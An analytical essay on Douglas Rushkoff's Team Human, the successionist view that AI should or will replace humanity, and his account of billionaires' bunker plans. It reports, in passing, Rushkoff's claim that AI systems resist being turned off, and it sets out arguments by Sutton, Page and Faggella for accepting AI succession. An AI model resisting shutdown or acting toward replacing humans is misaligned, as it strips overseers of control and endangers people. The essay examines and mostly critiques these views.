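# Douglas Rushkoff's Team Human and the argument against replacing humanity with machines

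## The view that machines should succeed humans, and Rushkoff's reply

Douglas Rushkoff (born 1961) is an American media theorist and a professor at Queens College, part of the City University of New York, where he teaches media theory and digital economics. He began as an internet enthusiast. His book *Cyberia* (1994) treated computer networks, raves and psychedelic drugs as parts of one counterculture. Its first publisher had dropped it, expecting the internet to be over by 1993. In the interview *Human After All*, Rushkoff says he first became aware of an anti-human agenda in technology around 1993, and he has since blamed *Wired* magazine, then new, for recasting the internet as a source of endless growth for the stock market. Most of his later work criticises the industry that grew up around the internet. "Team Human" is his name for people who hold that humans deserve a place in the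 future. It is also the title of his podcast, launched in 2016, and his 2019 book.

Rushkoff coined the name "Team Human" in response to the view, now called successionism, that it is good, or at least acceptable, for machines to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence.

### The panel exchange

Rushkoff gives his fullest account of the exchange in a video for Big Think, where he recalls sharing a panel with "a famous transhumanist", a supporter of the movement to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and the biological body. The man argued that people must accept that they will pass the torch of evolution to their "digital successors" at the singularity, the predicted point when machine intelligence outpaces human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. After that, he said, humans should stay only as long as they were needed to keep the lights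 on for the computers, and then fade into oblivion. Rushkoff objected that humans are still special and deserve a place in the digital future. He said they are quirky and ambiguous, and have David Lynch films and weird yoga positions. When the man replied that Rushkoff was "just saying that because you're human", Rushkoff accepted the charge and decided he was on Team Human.

The details of Rushkoff's story change between tellings. An early version appears in the transcript of *Virtually Human*, a Virtual Futures panel that he moderated at IBM in New York in August 2015. There he describes a "West Coast singularity trend" of people who tell him that the history of the cosmos is information striving for complexity, and that humans matter only while they keep the machines going. When he says that humans matter, "they say" he only thinks so because he is one. The name Team Human does not appear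 in the transcript. By the time of the book tour, when Shareable reported on an evening in Palo Alto, the opponent was a single "technologist" on one panel, and Rushkoff's answer now included the words "guilty as charged". In *Team Human*, a talk at the Techonomy conference, he told the story in the present tense, as something that happens when he makes his case to "a singularity person like Kurzweil".

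That phrase bears on who the man was. According to MediaPost's *Douglas Rushkoff*, he refused to name him at a talk in New York, and the reporter presumed that he meant Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did much to popularise the singularity. Rushkoff's remark at Techonomy gives that guess some support, but "like Kurzweil" doesn't identify the man. Every version of the story depends on Rushkoff's own word, and he probably heard the retort from several people over some years and settled on one scene in which to tell it.

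On the IBM panel, Rushkoff put the retort to Martine Rothblatt, a technology executive whose book explores what people would owe to "mind clones", software that someone takes to be a copy of a human mind. She called the West Coast outlook "totally hubristic" and said that appreciating plants and individual people was purpose enough for the whole universe, though she was presumably the person on stage most likely to side with the machines. Her response shows that a person can take digital minds entirely seriously and still see no reason for machines to replace humans.

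### Desirable, inevitable, a merger or an escape

Rushkoff tends to treat his opponents as a single camp. In an essay quoted in CleanTechnica's *Is “The Event” About The Future Of Technology Or Transcending The Human* (2019), he lists Elon Musk colonising Mars, Peter Thiel reversing ageing, and Sam Altman and Kurzweil uploading their minds to computers, and concludes that for the wealthy men he had met, technology is about "just one thing: escape". But people who want to upload their minds want to go on living, while the transhumanist on the panel wanted humans to accept that they would not. There are at least four separate claims here: that replacement by machines is desirable, that it is inevitable, that humans should merge with machines, and that a few people should get away from everyone else. The last, like the billionaires' bunkers, is about who survives a disaster. The other three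 each have public defenders.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks replacing humanity could be desirable. In September 2025 he gathered an invited audience at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over from them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Faggella objected to questions that "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he would be content if no humans survived, because AIs had been trained on human writing and something of the human spirit would live on in them. Google co-founder Larry Page had made a similar case in an argument with Musk about a decade earlier. Page said that digital life was, in the physicist Max Tegmark's wording, "the natural and desirable next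 step" in cosmic evolution. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* reproduces Tegmark's account.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), says that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of these movements, quotes him in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Advice against resisting has a point only if resistance might work. In that case the succession is not inevitable, and Sutton needs a reason to think that the outcome is good. Rushkoff's West Coast acquaintances made the same unsupported step when they argued from a trend in the history of matter to a duty to stand aside.

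Kurzweil belongs with the advocates of merger. At Techonomy, Rushkoff attributed to him the statement "The future for humanity is extinction", but Kurzweil's published words do not fit it well. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes the singularity as a period in which people combine their own brain power, including their personality quirks, with that of computers. His more recent forecast, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), has people by 2045 "merging with the intelligence we have created". Both describe people extending their abilities. However, Kurzweil has also said that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate", which Rushkoff may be interpreting as extinction.

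Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also argued for merger. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), an article for *The Nation*, cites a 2017 blog post in which Altman said humanity could either serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or work out "what a successful merge looks like". In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people and not "entities to replace them". Torres does not believe this reassurance. An uploaded person would have no body, would never age and could share memories with others at will. Torres concludes that such a being would belong to a new species, so a complete merger would still replace humanity. This is a serious objection to full uploading, but Torres is much less convincing in treating students who hand their essays to a chatbot as a step towards the same outcome.

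It is hard to say how many people hold these views. The Vox reporter judged that successionism "is not a fringe view" because the guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. But people attend symposiums for many reasons, and the reporter had agreed to name only the keynote speakers. Faggella told a dissenting speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. Some guests hoped to keep an improved humanity going, while others were happy to see humanity end. The reporting does show that some people who work on advanced AI will say, at least anonymously, that human extinction would be acceptable to them.

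Rushkoff says "digital successors" and "pass the torch". He does not use the word "successionism" in any of these tellings or in his recent essay, *Money is a Forever Chemical, AI is Forever Slop* (2026). He groups his opponents together because he thinks they share a motive. In the Big Think video he says that uploading looks to him like flight from everything frightening about being alive (death, babies, strangers, moisture), and that the wish to transcend humanity makes it easier to send children into caves to dig up metals for phones. His account of the motive is a guess about other people's psychology. He gives no evidence that the wish to transcend humanity makes exploiting children easier, and companies were treating miners badly long before anybody talked of a singularity.

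### The case for succession

The best argument for successionism, which requires no contempt for people, starts from the idea that a life's worth depends on what goes on inside it, such as experience, understanding or care for others, and not on species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that consciousness does not depend on carbon-based neurons and that silicon processors could in principle produce it too. If so, artificial minds could one day have everything that makes human lives valuable, perhaps much more of it, and live in places where humans cannot. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame, possibly the rarest thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. On this view, if a better torch came along, it would be strange to let the flame stay small out of fondness for the old one. Page called that fondness "speciesism", meaning a prejudice in favour of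 one's own species, by analogy with racism.

A commenter on the essay *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* offers a gentler version of this view. The commenter rejects any scheme to maximise some quantity like intelligence or entropy, and instead imagines future people who have come to know a particular AI as compassionate, intelligent and poetic. Their support for succession would come from admiring that AI as an individual.

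At the IBM panel, the sociologist Steve Fuller defended the successionist view by comparing machines to women and ethnic minorities, who he argued won citizenship only as societies learned to define belonging more abstractly and stopped judging people by their bodies. This is a good argument for admitting machines, but enfranchisement has always added members without removing existing ones. Giving artificial minds equal standing would not entitle them to the whole planet. To justify replacement, a successionist also has to treat value as a total to be increased, and living people as containers that may be swapped for better ones. Many people who would grant rights to a conscious machine will reject that step.

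Rushkoff also objects that nobody knows where consciousness comes from. Until people understand what they are, he says, they "shouldn't get rid of us". This objection holds even on successionist terms, because if the machines that take over turn out to feel nothing, consciousness will be lost and nobody will be left to restore it. Faggella can answer that he only wants a *worthy* successor, one that carries consciousness forward, but then he needs to explain how anyone would check. Rushkoff overreaches when he says that only computer engineers think they know what consciousness is, but the argument for caution doesn't depend on that claim.

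### "You're just saying that because you're human"

The transhumanist's retort is logically weak, because a human who says that humans matter may be both self-interested and right. The retort also applies to the transhumanist, who was human too and whose taste for complexity is a human taste. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* develops this counter-charge, arguing that people who build AI feel a painful tension between their work and its dangers, and so are drawn to stories in which the work makes them heroes on the right side of history. Successionism is one of the less common of these stories. This could well explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't refute the idea, just as the transhumanist's retort doesn't refute Rushkoff.

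The retort does work, though, against the defence Rushkoff had just given. He had offered the panel a list of lovable traits, as if to persuade a neutral judge that humans had earned their place, but a human drew up that list and filled it with things humans happen to be good at. The defence also depends on what machines can't yet do. If a machine came to enjoy ambiguity, the list would start to count in the machine's favour. The list also ties a person's place to having these traits, yet someone who can't stand David Lynch presumably deserves the future as much as anyone else.

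"Guilty as charged" is a better answer because it doesn't appeal to a neutral judge. A mother who pulls her own child out of a river first does not have to show that hers is the best child in the water. The Vox reporter makes the same argument more generally, saying that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". People have also defended racism and nationalism as loyalty to one's own, but those loyalties are objectionable because of what they do to other people. Declining to die out takes nothing from anyone who exists, and machines that nobody has built yet have no claim for humans to refuse.

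If conscious machines existed, loyalty to humans would not be enough to settle how to treat them, and it certainly would not justify cruelty to them. Rushkoff does not use loyalty that way. He says that Team Human is against nobody except those who want to get rid of the humans, and that "humans deserve a place". Loyalty to one's own kind seems to support a claim that modest without further argument, though much more would be needed to justify humans ruling over other minds permanently.

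### The essay that launched the podcast

Rushkoff (2016) announced a weekly podcast under the new name in *Team Human*, an essay published on Medium on 5 September. He says his previous book, *Throwing Rocks at the Google Bus*, had brought in thousands of messages from companies, mayors and cooperatives asking how to spread prosperity more widely. He says he answered about 20,000 of them individually before deciding to put people with better answers than his on the air.

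The essay argues against two ideas. The first is the market's valuation of people by their usefulness, which Rushkoff calls "utility value". If we accept that measure, he writes, we have already lost the argument, because machines will always have more utility value than humans. The second is the account of evolution he had complained about at IBM, which he now attributes to scientists and the heads of leading technology companies. In this account, humans are a temporary stage in information's journey towards complexity, they become obsolete the moment AI outpaces them, and any wish to stay around is hubris. He calls this a "perverted" understanding of evolution but does not explain the error. He replies to both ideas that markets and technologies are "not new gods" but things people made to improve their own lives.

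Rushkoff's complaint about the market applies much more widely than his complaint about evolution. An employer can replace staff with software simply because it costs less, without believing anything about the destiny of the cosmos. But a wage has only ever been a price for work, and societies that pay wages also look after infants and the very old, who produce nothing for sale. Rushkoff's conclusion that "all is surely lost" follows only where people treat the price of their labour as their whole worth, and he offers more assertion than evidence that this is happening.

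The guests he promised suggest that his main target was economic. They included the debt activists Astra Taylor and Tom Gokey, the Occupy Wall Street founder Micah White and the cooperative organiser Esteban Kelly, and he named no AI researcher. A year later, in September 2017, he released an edited recording of the IBM panel as an episode, in which listeners heard the other side from Rothblatt and Fuller.

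## The argument of Team Human

*Team Human*, published in January 2019, grew out of Rushkoff's podcast monologues and consists of 100 short numbered statements. Rushkoff told Greg Epstein in a TechCrunch interview that he saw it "less as an argument than as an experience". Matthews (2019) observed in *Being Human Is a Team Sport* that the book's sentences "don't pause long enough to explain themselves". Anyone who wants to test the argument therefore has to assemble it, partly from excerpts and interviews released around the same time as the book.

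Rushkoff argues roughly that people will lose to machines if usefulness is the measure of a person. That measure comes from markets, not from evolution, and people have built it into their technology. Humans became what they are by cooperating, so tools that isolate them also weaken them. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say that a machine could copy or replace it. Rushkoff concludes that humans deserve a place in the future and should fit technology to themselves instead of the other way round.

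### Figure and ground

Rushkoff borrows the terms "figure" and "ground" from the study of pictures. In the drawing known as Rubin's vase, viewers see either a vase or two faces, depending on which part they see as the subject (the figure) and which as the background (the ground). Rushkoff thinks inventions cause a similar switch, in which the "original subject becomes the new object." People make something to serve a purpose, it grows important enough to reshape their surroundings, and they end up serving it.

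Rushkoff uses cars as one example in *Human After All*. Manufacturers sold them to workers as weekend freedom, towns then spread out to suit them, and now many Americans need a car to see anybody. His 2018 TED talk, *How to be “Team Human” in the Digital Future*, makes a similar point about public education, which he says once gave coal miners the dignity of being able to read a novel after work but has since become job training at public expense. This history of schooling is too neat, since governments that founded public schools also wanted punctual workers and loyal citizens, but the general pattern is still easy to recognise.

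In *Team Human*, the reversal of figure and ground means that a means has become an end. The terms can be confusing because Rushkoff used them differently in *Landscapes* (2015), an essay about where people direct their attention. There he complained that people see digital technology as the figure when it is really the ground, an environment in which humans think together. The book is about whose purposes count, and only a claim about purposes can be a basis for deciding how to treat people.

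When the reversal extends to how people see themselves, it leads to "mechanomorphism", the converse of anthropomorphism, which means seeing and treating humans as if they were machines. In MEET's *Rushkoff*, Rushkoff says that people who work with computers all day start trying to "process" information and to "multi-task". Mechanical descriptions of people are often harmless, and thinking of the heart as a pump may help a surgeon save a life. They do harm when an employer mistakes them for a full account of a person and sees needs that machines lack, such as rest or company, as defects.

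### Where the measure comes from

Rushkoff's claim that machines will "always" have greater utility value is too strong even as an economic claim, because employers also compare costs, and a less capable worker can be cheaper. The more interesting claim is that judging people by their utility value is a choice. *Team Human vs. Team AI* (2019), which Rushkoff adapted from the book for strategy+business, shows how a company can build a measure into software. A social media company gives its software the goal of raising traffic. The software tries many things and keeps what works, including showing people pictures of their former lovers having fun. Pursuing that goal can therefore make users jealous even if nobody at the company intended it.

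Rushkoff traces such goals to investors. He told Knowledge at Wharton that Twitter could have remained a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, but that platforms had to show their backers returns of 100 or 1,000 times the investment, which required extracting more from their users. In The Future of Work podcast's *Douglas Rushkoff Transcript* (2019), he says that Silicon Valley investors see employees as a problem because a company that needs people can't grow without limit. The largest technology companies employ many people, so he exaggerates, but the incentive he describes is real.

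The TED talk extends this to creativity. Once investors treat the future as something to bet on, Rushkoff argues, people's data becomes valuable because it allows prediction, while their creativity is only noise that makes prediction harder. He told NIM that platforms work out a user's likely future and then try to make it more likely. This is plausible for advertising, which benefits when shoppers are predictable, but less plausible for a platform as a whole, which also depends on the new jokes, songs and quarrels its users post for free.

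Rushkoff's history of how markets came to value people this way is shaky. He dates the system's origin to the eleventh century in one interview and to the 1300s and 1400s in another. He also says that aristocrats invented employment to stop ordinary people from getting rich, by forcing them to work for chartered monopolies. But wage labour is much older than chartered companies, and most Europeans went on working the land for centuries after the first charters. His argument depends only on the point that people adopted the market's measure and could adopt another. Rushkoff writes in the book that to intervene in the machine is "simply a refusal to accept any particular outcome as inevitable" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2019). That answers anyone who calls replacement a law of nature, but showing that the market's measure is a bad one takes a separate argument about what people are worth.

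### The driver and the app

Rushkoff's best example is the ride-hailing driver. The company values her for the fares she brings in and the data she produces. According to *Team Human vs. Team AI*, the app on her phone records how she drives, and algorithms combine the records of thousands of drivers to write software for driverless cars. Workers in the outsourcing era complained when managers told them to train their cheaper replacements, but the driver may not know that she is training hers.

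As Rushkoff points out in the TED talk, the app has no button for drivers to discuss their working conditions or form a union. Chat functions are among the easiest things to build, so the button is missing because of the owners' wishes rather than a technical limit. The drivers don't own the company, and neither do the towns whose streets it uses.

The lack of a button for ride-hailing drivers to contact one another supports Rushkoff's argument better than the app's recordings of their driving do. A phone on a dashboard can log position, speed and braking, but it generally doesn't detect a cyclist in the next lane, and companies such as Waymo have relied heavily on their own cars with cameras and laser sensors. Rushkoff has a stronger case in the websites that pay people pennies to answer questions computers can't, then use the answers for machine learning. Drivers have also found one another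 without a button, through messaging groups and in airport car parks, and have gone on strike, so the app's design makes solidarity harder but doesn't prevent it.

The driver is wronged because she supplies the knowledge and the owners keep the software. If she owned part of the software, the recording might be a good bargain. This objection does not depend on consciousness, because software can take her job without feeling anything. Rushkoff also does not want to save the job for its own sake. He writes that America already has surplus food and housing, and that jobs now serve mainly to justify a person's share. If a jobless future were close, people should celebrate and discuss how to distribute the surplus, perhaps through a universal basic income.

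However, the same article recommends hiring ten farmers or nurses instead of using one robotic tractor or caregiver, arguing that machines require mining, use a lot of energy and produce toxic waste. This is an argument for keeping jobs after all, and it depends on a comparison of costs that Rushkoff doesn't provide.

### What cooperation can show

Isolation matters so much to Rushkoff because he thinks cooperation made humans human. He says sharing separated true humans from other hominids, because they waited to eat until they had brought the food home. Fair Observer quotes his conclusion that capitalism's self-interested individual is "at odds with our social evolution and our neurobiology". Yet disconnected people make better consumers, he told Kate Silver, because they buy things to make up for the company they lack.

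Rushkoff overcorrects on Darwin. Natural selection can favour cooperation, as Darwin knew, but Rushkoff told Knowledge at Wharton that evolution isn't about individuals competing to survive "at all". His own example on the Future of Work podcast, in which a cow leaves the herd and is killed by lions hunting in a pack, counts against him because the lions cooperate to kill the cow. He also writes that more advanced primates live in bigger groups, but orangutans live mostly alone and baboons live in large troops, and few people would call baboons more advanced.

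A deeper problem is that Rushkoff reads a direction into evolution, which he objects to when others say that the cosmos strives for complexity. He calls the growth of social groups the best guide to "evolution's trajectory". But if a trend towards complexity can't oblige humans to stand aside, neither can a trend towards sociability oblige anyone to keep them. Humans also have a long history of raiding their neighbours, and that history doesn't give anyone the right to start a war.

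The history does suggest that people need company. A species that evolved in groups probably suffers in isolation, and a tool that leaves people lonelier harms them. The evidence for that has to come from people alive now, and here Rushkoff relies on physiological claims that he states very confidently. He says in the TED talk that people on a video call can't see each other's irises open or breathing fall into rhythm, so "the mirror neurons never fire" and the hormone oxytocin never flows. Yet he told Knowledge at Wharton about the long, intimate telephone calls of his youth, when the callers couldn't see each other at all.

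### Consciousness, copies and successors

In the Big Think video, Rushkoff compares the brain to soil. He says nobody fully understands what goes on in a square centimetre of soil, so nobody understands the brain. He adds that every simulation misses something, as a CD misses something of the jazz club. This is a good argument against confident plans for mind uploading, because an engineer who doesn't know which features of a brain matter can't know whether the copy has kept them. Egginton goes further in *Consciousness can't be uploaded*, arguing that minds can't truly be known and so can't be copied at all. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), disagrees with Egginton and thinks no law of physics prevents uploading, though the details may take centuries. Rushkoff could accept that timetable and still argue against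 replacing humans in the meantime.

But a successor doesn't have to be a copy. An interviewee in Nautilus separates the question of whether a machine is conscious from the question of whether an uploaded mind would be you or only a duplicate. Only the first question applies to Faggella's "worthy successor." Conscious beings can also arise without anyone understanding consciousness, as they did through evolution and do whenever people have children. So Rushkoff's premise supports only his plea to wait, because nobody could be sure of having made a conscious successor. It doesn't show that making one is impossible.

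His premise also undermines his own claim that the perfect simulated world is "dead". If nobody knows the source of consciousness, he doesn't know that the simulated world lacks it. He may be relying instead on his doubts about materialism. Brain Pickings' *Why Consciousness Exists* (2015) quotes him attacking science's "unearned commitment to materialism", including the idea that consciousness is a by-product of matter. Someone with those doubts might well expect a computer to feel nothing, but successionists can reject the view of consciousness behind that expectation.

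### Ability and worth

"I think human beings have certain abilities and value that machines don't," Rushkoff says in PCMA's *Keeping the Future Human*. This combines two defences of humanity, one based on what humans can do and the other on their worth regardless of ability.

The defence of humanity based on human abilities has become much weaker since Rushkoff made it in 2019. He wrote that computers lacked "improvisational logic" and compensated with massive computing power. He described driving, translating and collaborating with people as mind-bogglingly complex tasks for a machine, and thought that algorithms could produce "fascinating imitations" of songs and screenplays. By late 2026, AI systems translate fluently, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, with no existing proof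 to imitate. People may keep an advantage in some things, perhaps in comforting one another.

The argument from worth has held up better. Shareable reports that Rushkoff began one talk on the book with Fred Rogers, the American children's television host, who used to tell people that they were fine just as they were. Rushkoff said that humans have inherent value and don't have to earn it. Advances in AI can't weaken this claim, because it doesn't depend on how humans compare with machines.

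The weakness of this claim is that Rushkoff mostly asserts it. He comes closest to giving a reason in a passage of the book that names consciousness as the most important thing that measures of job performance leave out. Basing standing on consciousness would put an infant and a professor on equal terms, but it would also give standing to any machine that turned out to be conscious, which Rushkoff might not welcome.

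### An economy that needs nobody

Rushkoff's later economic essays show why the difference between worth and bargaining power matters. In November 2025 he published *When AIs become consumers* in Fast Company and a longer version, *The Joy of Becoming Worthless…except to each other*, on Substack. Both start from an old puzzle about automation. If AI takes half of all office jobs and robots take the blue-collar ones, who will earn enough to buy what companies sell? Even Henry Ford understood that his workers had to earn enough to buy his cars.

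In the plan that Rushkoff attributes to technology billionaires, AI systems become the customers. An AI agent does a job for a corporation, is paid in cryptocurrency, and spends it on the energy, memory and processing power it needs for the next job. Trillions of artificial customers replace nine billion human ones, and the owners no longer need other people as workers or buyers. The owners keep the rest of humanity under control until it "presumably" dies out.

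Rushkoff names nobody who holds this plan, and in the longer version he says he doesn't think it would work. Its economics is flawed. When an agent buys electricity to do a company's work, the electricity is a business cost, like coal for a factory, and somebody still has to want the final product. That could be the owners themselves, who wouldn't need customers at all if machines grew their food, built their houses and guarded their gates. This simpler version is more worrying than Rushkoff's, because workers have won wages and rights partly by being able to withhold work that somebody needed, and their inherent worth doesn't give them that leverage.

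Rushkoff nevertheless presents the prospect as good news, comparing it to owners freeing enslaved people they no longer need. People could go back to farming, healing, teaching and building for one another, as members of the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain already do. But they would need land, which the rich may still want even if they have no use for the people living on it. Both essays open with the claim that the very rich are buying up bankrupt farms, yet both later say that food and housing will no longer be worth investors' attention.

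The longer essay also says that AI systems resist being turned off, and that their urge to complete a task is as strong as the human urge to procreate. Yet MediaPost quotes Rushkoff telling a New York audience in 2019 that technology "doesn't want anything".

### Using the tools

Rushkoff does not oppose AI as such. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he "wouldn't blame technology for almost anything", and he uses AI himself. In *Douglas Rushkoff Interview*, he tells Jon that Claude Cowork, an AI assistant from Anthropic, saved him four or five hours of assembling payment requests from spreadsheets and PDFs. But when he asked an AI to find material for a book proposal in 200 of his columns, it kept treating each column as the main idea of the book, and he needed a few days to recover his own line of thought.

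Rushkoff now thinks people should use AI only after they have done their main thinking, for instance to find philosophers who support an argument. He also prefers small, specialised systems to a few enormous ones. He worries that workers will use AI to produce more and so raise their "apparent utility value", which would put them back in the contest that he advised them to leave in the book.

Rushkoff says his view of the technology's importance depends on the day. Machines Like Us' *Douglas Rushkoff Doesn't Want to Talk About AI* (2024) describes him as unwilling to see generative AI as a ground-shifting technology. That opinion was defensible in July 2024 but is much harder to defend now.

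### "Find the others"

The book ends with the words "find the others", which Rushkoff took from Timothy Leary, the psychedelics advocate. Leary gave this advice to a student who had seen on a drug trip that the world was one and wanted to know what to do next. Leary meant people who had had the same experience. Rushkoff extends the phrase to people one disagrees with, including young supporters of Donald Trump, and asks readers to find out what those people are afraid of.

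This is a thin programme, and in *Human After All* Rushkoff concedes that the book is "not an activist blueprint" and calls it a "pre-activist message". He is more practical in interviews. He tells his students to spend ten minutes a week offline with another person. He advises founders to take less money at a lower valuation, so that investors can't force them to change course. In a July 2019 interview, he directs readers to their zoning board, their school board and community-supported agriculture, in which households pay a farm directly for a share of its crop. He also recommends platform cooperatives, which are apps owned by the people who work through them. He would rather spread the ownership of factories and towns in advance than tax the owners afterwards and pay everyone a basic income.

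Rushkoff's smaller remedies are more specific than his larger ones. Anyone can go to a zoning meeting, and a zoning board can sometimes refuse a data centre. Spreading ownership would do far more to change who gains from AI, but Rushkoff doesn't say who would transfer the shares, or under what law. A cooperative app would give the ride-hailing driver a vote, a larger part of each fare and a way to talk to her colleagues. It would not protect her from driverless cars unless the cooperative could afford to own those too.

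## The billionaires' escape plans and Rushkoff's later essays

Rushkoff's picture of owners who no longer need anyone else dates back to a 2017 meeting where five wealthy men asked him how to survive the collapse of society.

### The meeting at the resort

In his 2018 Medium essay *Survival of the Richest*, Rushkoff says he was invited to speak for the largest fee anyone had ever offered him, about half his annual salary as a professor. He expected to lecture to a hundred or so investment bankers, but five men "from the upper echelon of the hedge fund world" joined him at a plain round table and asked questions. They first asked about Ethereum versus bitcoin, then whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change. They also asked whether Kurzweil's consciousness would survive a move into the home that Google was supposedly building for his brain. Then the chief executive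 of a brokerage house, who had nearly finished an underground bunker, asked how he could keep authority over his security force "after the event".

"The Event" was the men's term for a disaster that brings down society, such as environmental collapse, social unrest, a nuclear explosion, a virus or a computer hack. They spent the rest of the hour on how to control their guards. They would need armed guards to hold off angry mobs, but they couldn't pay them once money was worthless, and the guards might choose a leader of their own. They considered putting locks on the food supply that only they could open, making the guards wear "disciplinary collars" in return for their survival, or replacing the guards with robots if anyone could build them in time.

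Rushkoff advised the men to treat their guards like family now, and added that an Event would be less likely if they ran the rest of their businesses in the same spirit. They were amused but unconvinced. The first suggestion is sensible for a bunker owner, but it doesn't help the hungry people outside the fence, since loyal guards would keep them out more reliably than resentful ones. The second matters more to Rushkoff. The men could reasonably have replied that a hedge-fund manager can't prevent a nuclear war by being kind to his staff, and that people can prepare for a disaster while also trying to prevent it. By Rushkoff's account, though, they had no interest in prevention because they thought it was too late.

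Descriptions of the men vary between tellings. In his TED talk, Rushkoff calls them "tech billionaires". *Douglas Rushkoff ’83 Explains the Post-Apocalyptic Plans of the Rich* (Chao, 2022), a profile for Princeton's alumni magazine, describes them as "five billionaires and millionaires". In WBUR's *In 'Survival of the Richest,' author Douglas Rushkoff examines the escape plans* (2022), Rushkoff says that two were definitely billionaires and that he couldn't establish the wealth of the other three. His stated fee has also dropped to a third of his salary. On the Next Big Idea Club podcast *How the Mega-Rich Plan to Outsmart Doomsday*, the host asked whether someone had really proposed a shock collar. Rushkoff replied, "Well, the equivalent," and described an implant that would give guards access to supplies but could also control them.

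The dates don't quite fit either. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, an extract from his later book, Rushkoff (2022) says he posted an article about the encounter before his flight home had landed. But the 2018 essay places the meeting "last year", and VICE's *Billionaires Are Building Luxury Bunkers to Escape Doomsday* dates the invitation to just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most of these changes look like the kind that happen when a story is told many times, and the five men, their questions and the hour spent discussing guards stay the same. The change from hedge funds to technology matters more, because Rushkoff later based a theory of Silicon Valley on the meeting, and the chief executive of a brokerage house is an odd representative of it.

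No other attendee appears to have publicly confirmed the meeting. Rushkoff has not named the men, as the South China Morning Post noted, and later reports of the conversation all rely on his account. There is separate evidence that rich people buy bunkers. For *Apocalypse now?*, an article in *The Independent*, Baxter interviewed Ron Hubbard, a Texas bunker builder who says he designed Mark Zuckerberg's shelter in Hawaii. Hubbard says the shelter is about 2,000 square feet and cost at most $2 million, far below the rumoured $50 million or more, and that many of his richest clients spend at most $500,000. This makes Rushkoff's story more plausible without confirming it. It also suggests that a bunker is a small precaution for many of these buyers, since $500,000 is very little to a billionaire.

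### The Mindset

Rushkoff expanded the essay into a book, also called *Survival of the Richest* (2022). In it, he uses "The Mindset" for the belief he thinks he encountered at the resort, that money and technology let a few people escape the harm they help cause. He compares it to building a car that goes fast enough to escape its own exhaust. Such a person tries to work out whether he can earn enough to protect himself from the damage he does by earning it, a calculation Rushkoff calls the "insulation equation."

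In *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse*, a favourable review for *The Nation*, Pollen (2024) highlights one of Rushkoff's better illustrations, Thomas Jefferson's dumbwaiter. It seemed to save labour by lifting food from the kitchen to the dining room, but its real use was to keep the enslaved people who served the meal out of his guests' sight. Rushkoff thinks digital business similarly keeps its mines and toxic waste far from the customer. Pollen also admires his account of projects such as ReGen Villages, which would build a self-sufficient community on virgin land instead of helping an existing village feed itself.

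A much less favorable review in The Conversation calls the Mindset a "frustratingly vague" term that sometimes means libertarianism and sometimes capitalism, colonialism or narcissism. It also objects that Rushkoff interviewed none of the technology billionaires he writes about and so doesn't really know what motivates them. The book even presents the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein as the model of a "billionaire prepper", though there is no record of Epstein expecting society to collapse.

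The complaint about vagueness is fair. Pollen, who likes the book, defines the Mindset as the tendency to put technological progress above human interests, which is a different idea from escaping the harm one causes. *Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires* (Rushkoff, 2022) lists so many ingredients of the Mindset, including atheism, faith in technology and a fear of nature and women, that few people could hold them all. Hubbard told Baxter that about 99% of his clients are "strong Christians". Defining the Mindset narrowly, as escaping the harm one causes, is clearer but fits only some of the disasters the men feared. A hedge fund may well contribute to climate change or social unrest, but it can't cause a solar storm, which the book also lists as a possible Event.

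Rushkoff's account of the men's motives is weaker still. In the book extract, he considers whether they were only playing a game and decides that they wanted him to judge the philosophy behind their plans, since they would have hired a security expert for practical advice. Yet by his own account they spent most of the hour on a practical question, how to control armed guards. In *Going Meta*, Rushkoff (2022) goes further and says that pandemics and climate change are "really only justifications" for such men's existing wish to rise above other people. But a man who fears pandemics would build the same bunker as a man who dislikes company, so we can't infer the motive from the bunker.

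His practical case against bunkers is better. A single contamination can ruin a sealed indoor garden, and nobody can deliver a replacement. An island needs regular shipments of parts for its solar panels and water filters, so its owner depends on supply chains more than people in a city do. The extract also describes J. C. Cole, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Latvia, who was trying to sell $3 million shares in fortified farms near New York. Cole told Rushkoff that he worried less about armed gangs than about a woman with a baby at the end of the driveway, asking for food. He therefore planned for his farms to become a model for others and improve the region's food supply. When Rushkoff wrote about him, nobody had invested.

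### Where bunkers and successors meet

Rushkoff sees the same outlook in bunker owners, who want to go on living as humans, and successionists, who accept that humans will end. In the 2018 essay, he argues that people who ignore the damage done by technology come to see "human beings as the problem and technology as the solution", which leaves them either to change humans or to get away from them. He says the future then culminates in uploading our minds or accepting technology as "our evolutionary successor".

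The men's plan for the guards is the best evidence for this connection. They wanted robots because robots wouldn't choose a leader of their own, so at least in that part of the plan, they treated human judgement as a problem that machines could solve. But the bunker owner distrusts other people and not himself, while the transhumanist on Rushkoff's panel thought that humans as a species had served their purpose, which would include bunker owners.

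Rushkoff's own reporting also counts against grouping the billionaires with people who want machines to succeed humanity. In *Going Meta*, he says the technology billionaires are "deathly afraid" of AI because it is the one thing that could rise above them. One asked that his remarks about AI stay off the record, in case a future AI read the book and marked him as an enemy. The billionaires may still build the machines if they expect to control them or to profit before anything goes wrong, and so help bring about a succession they would hate. Rushkoff could make that argument about the consequences of their actions without claiming that the two groups share a mindset.

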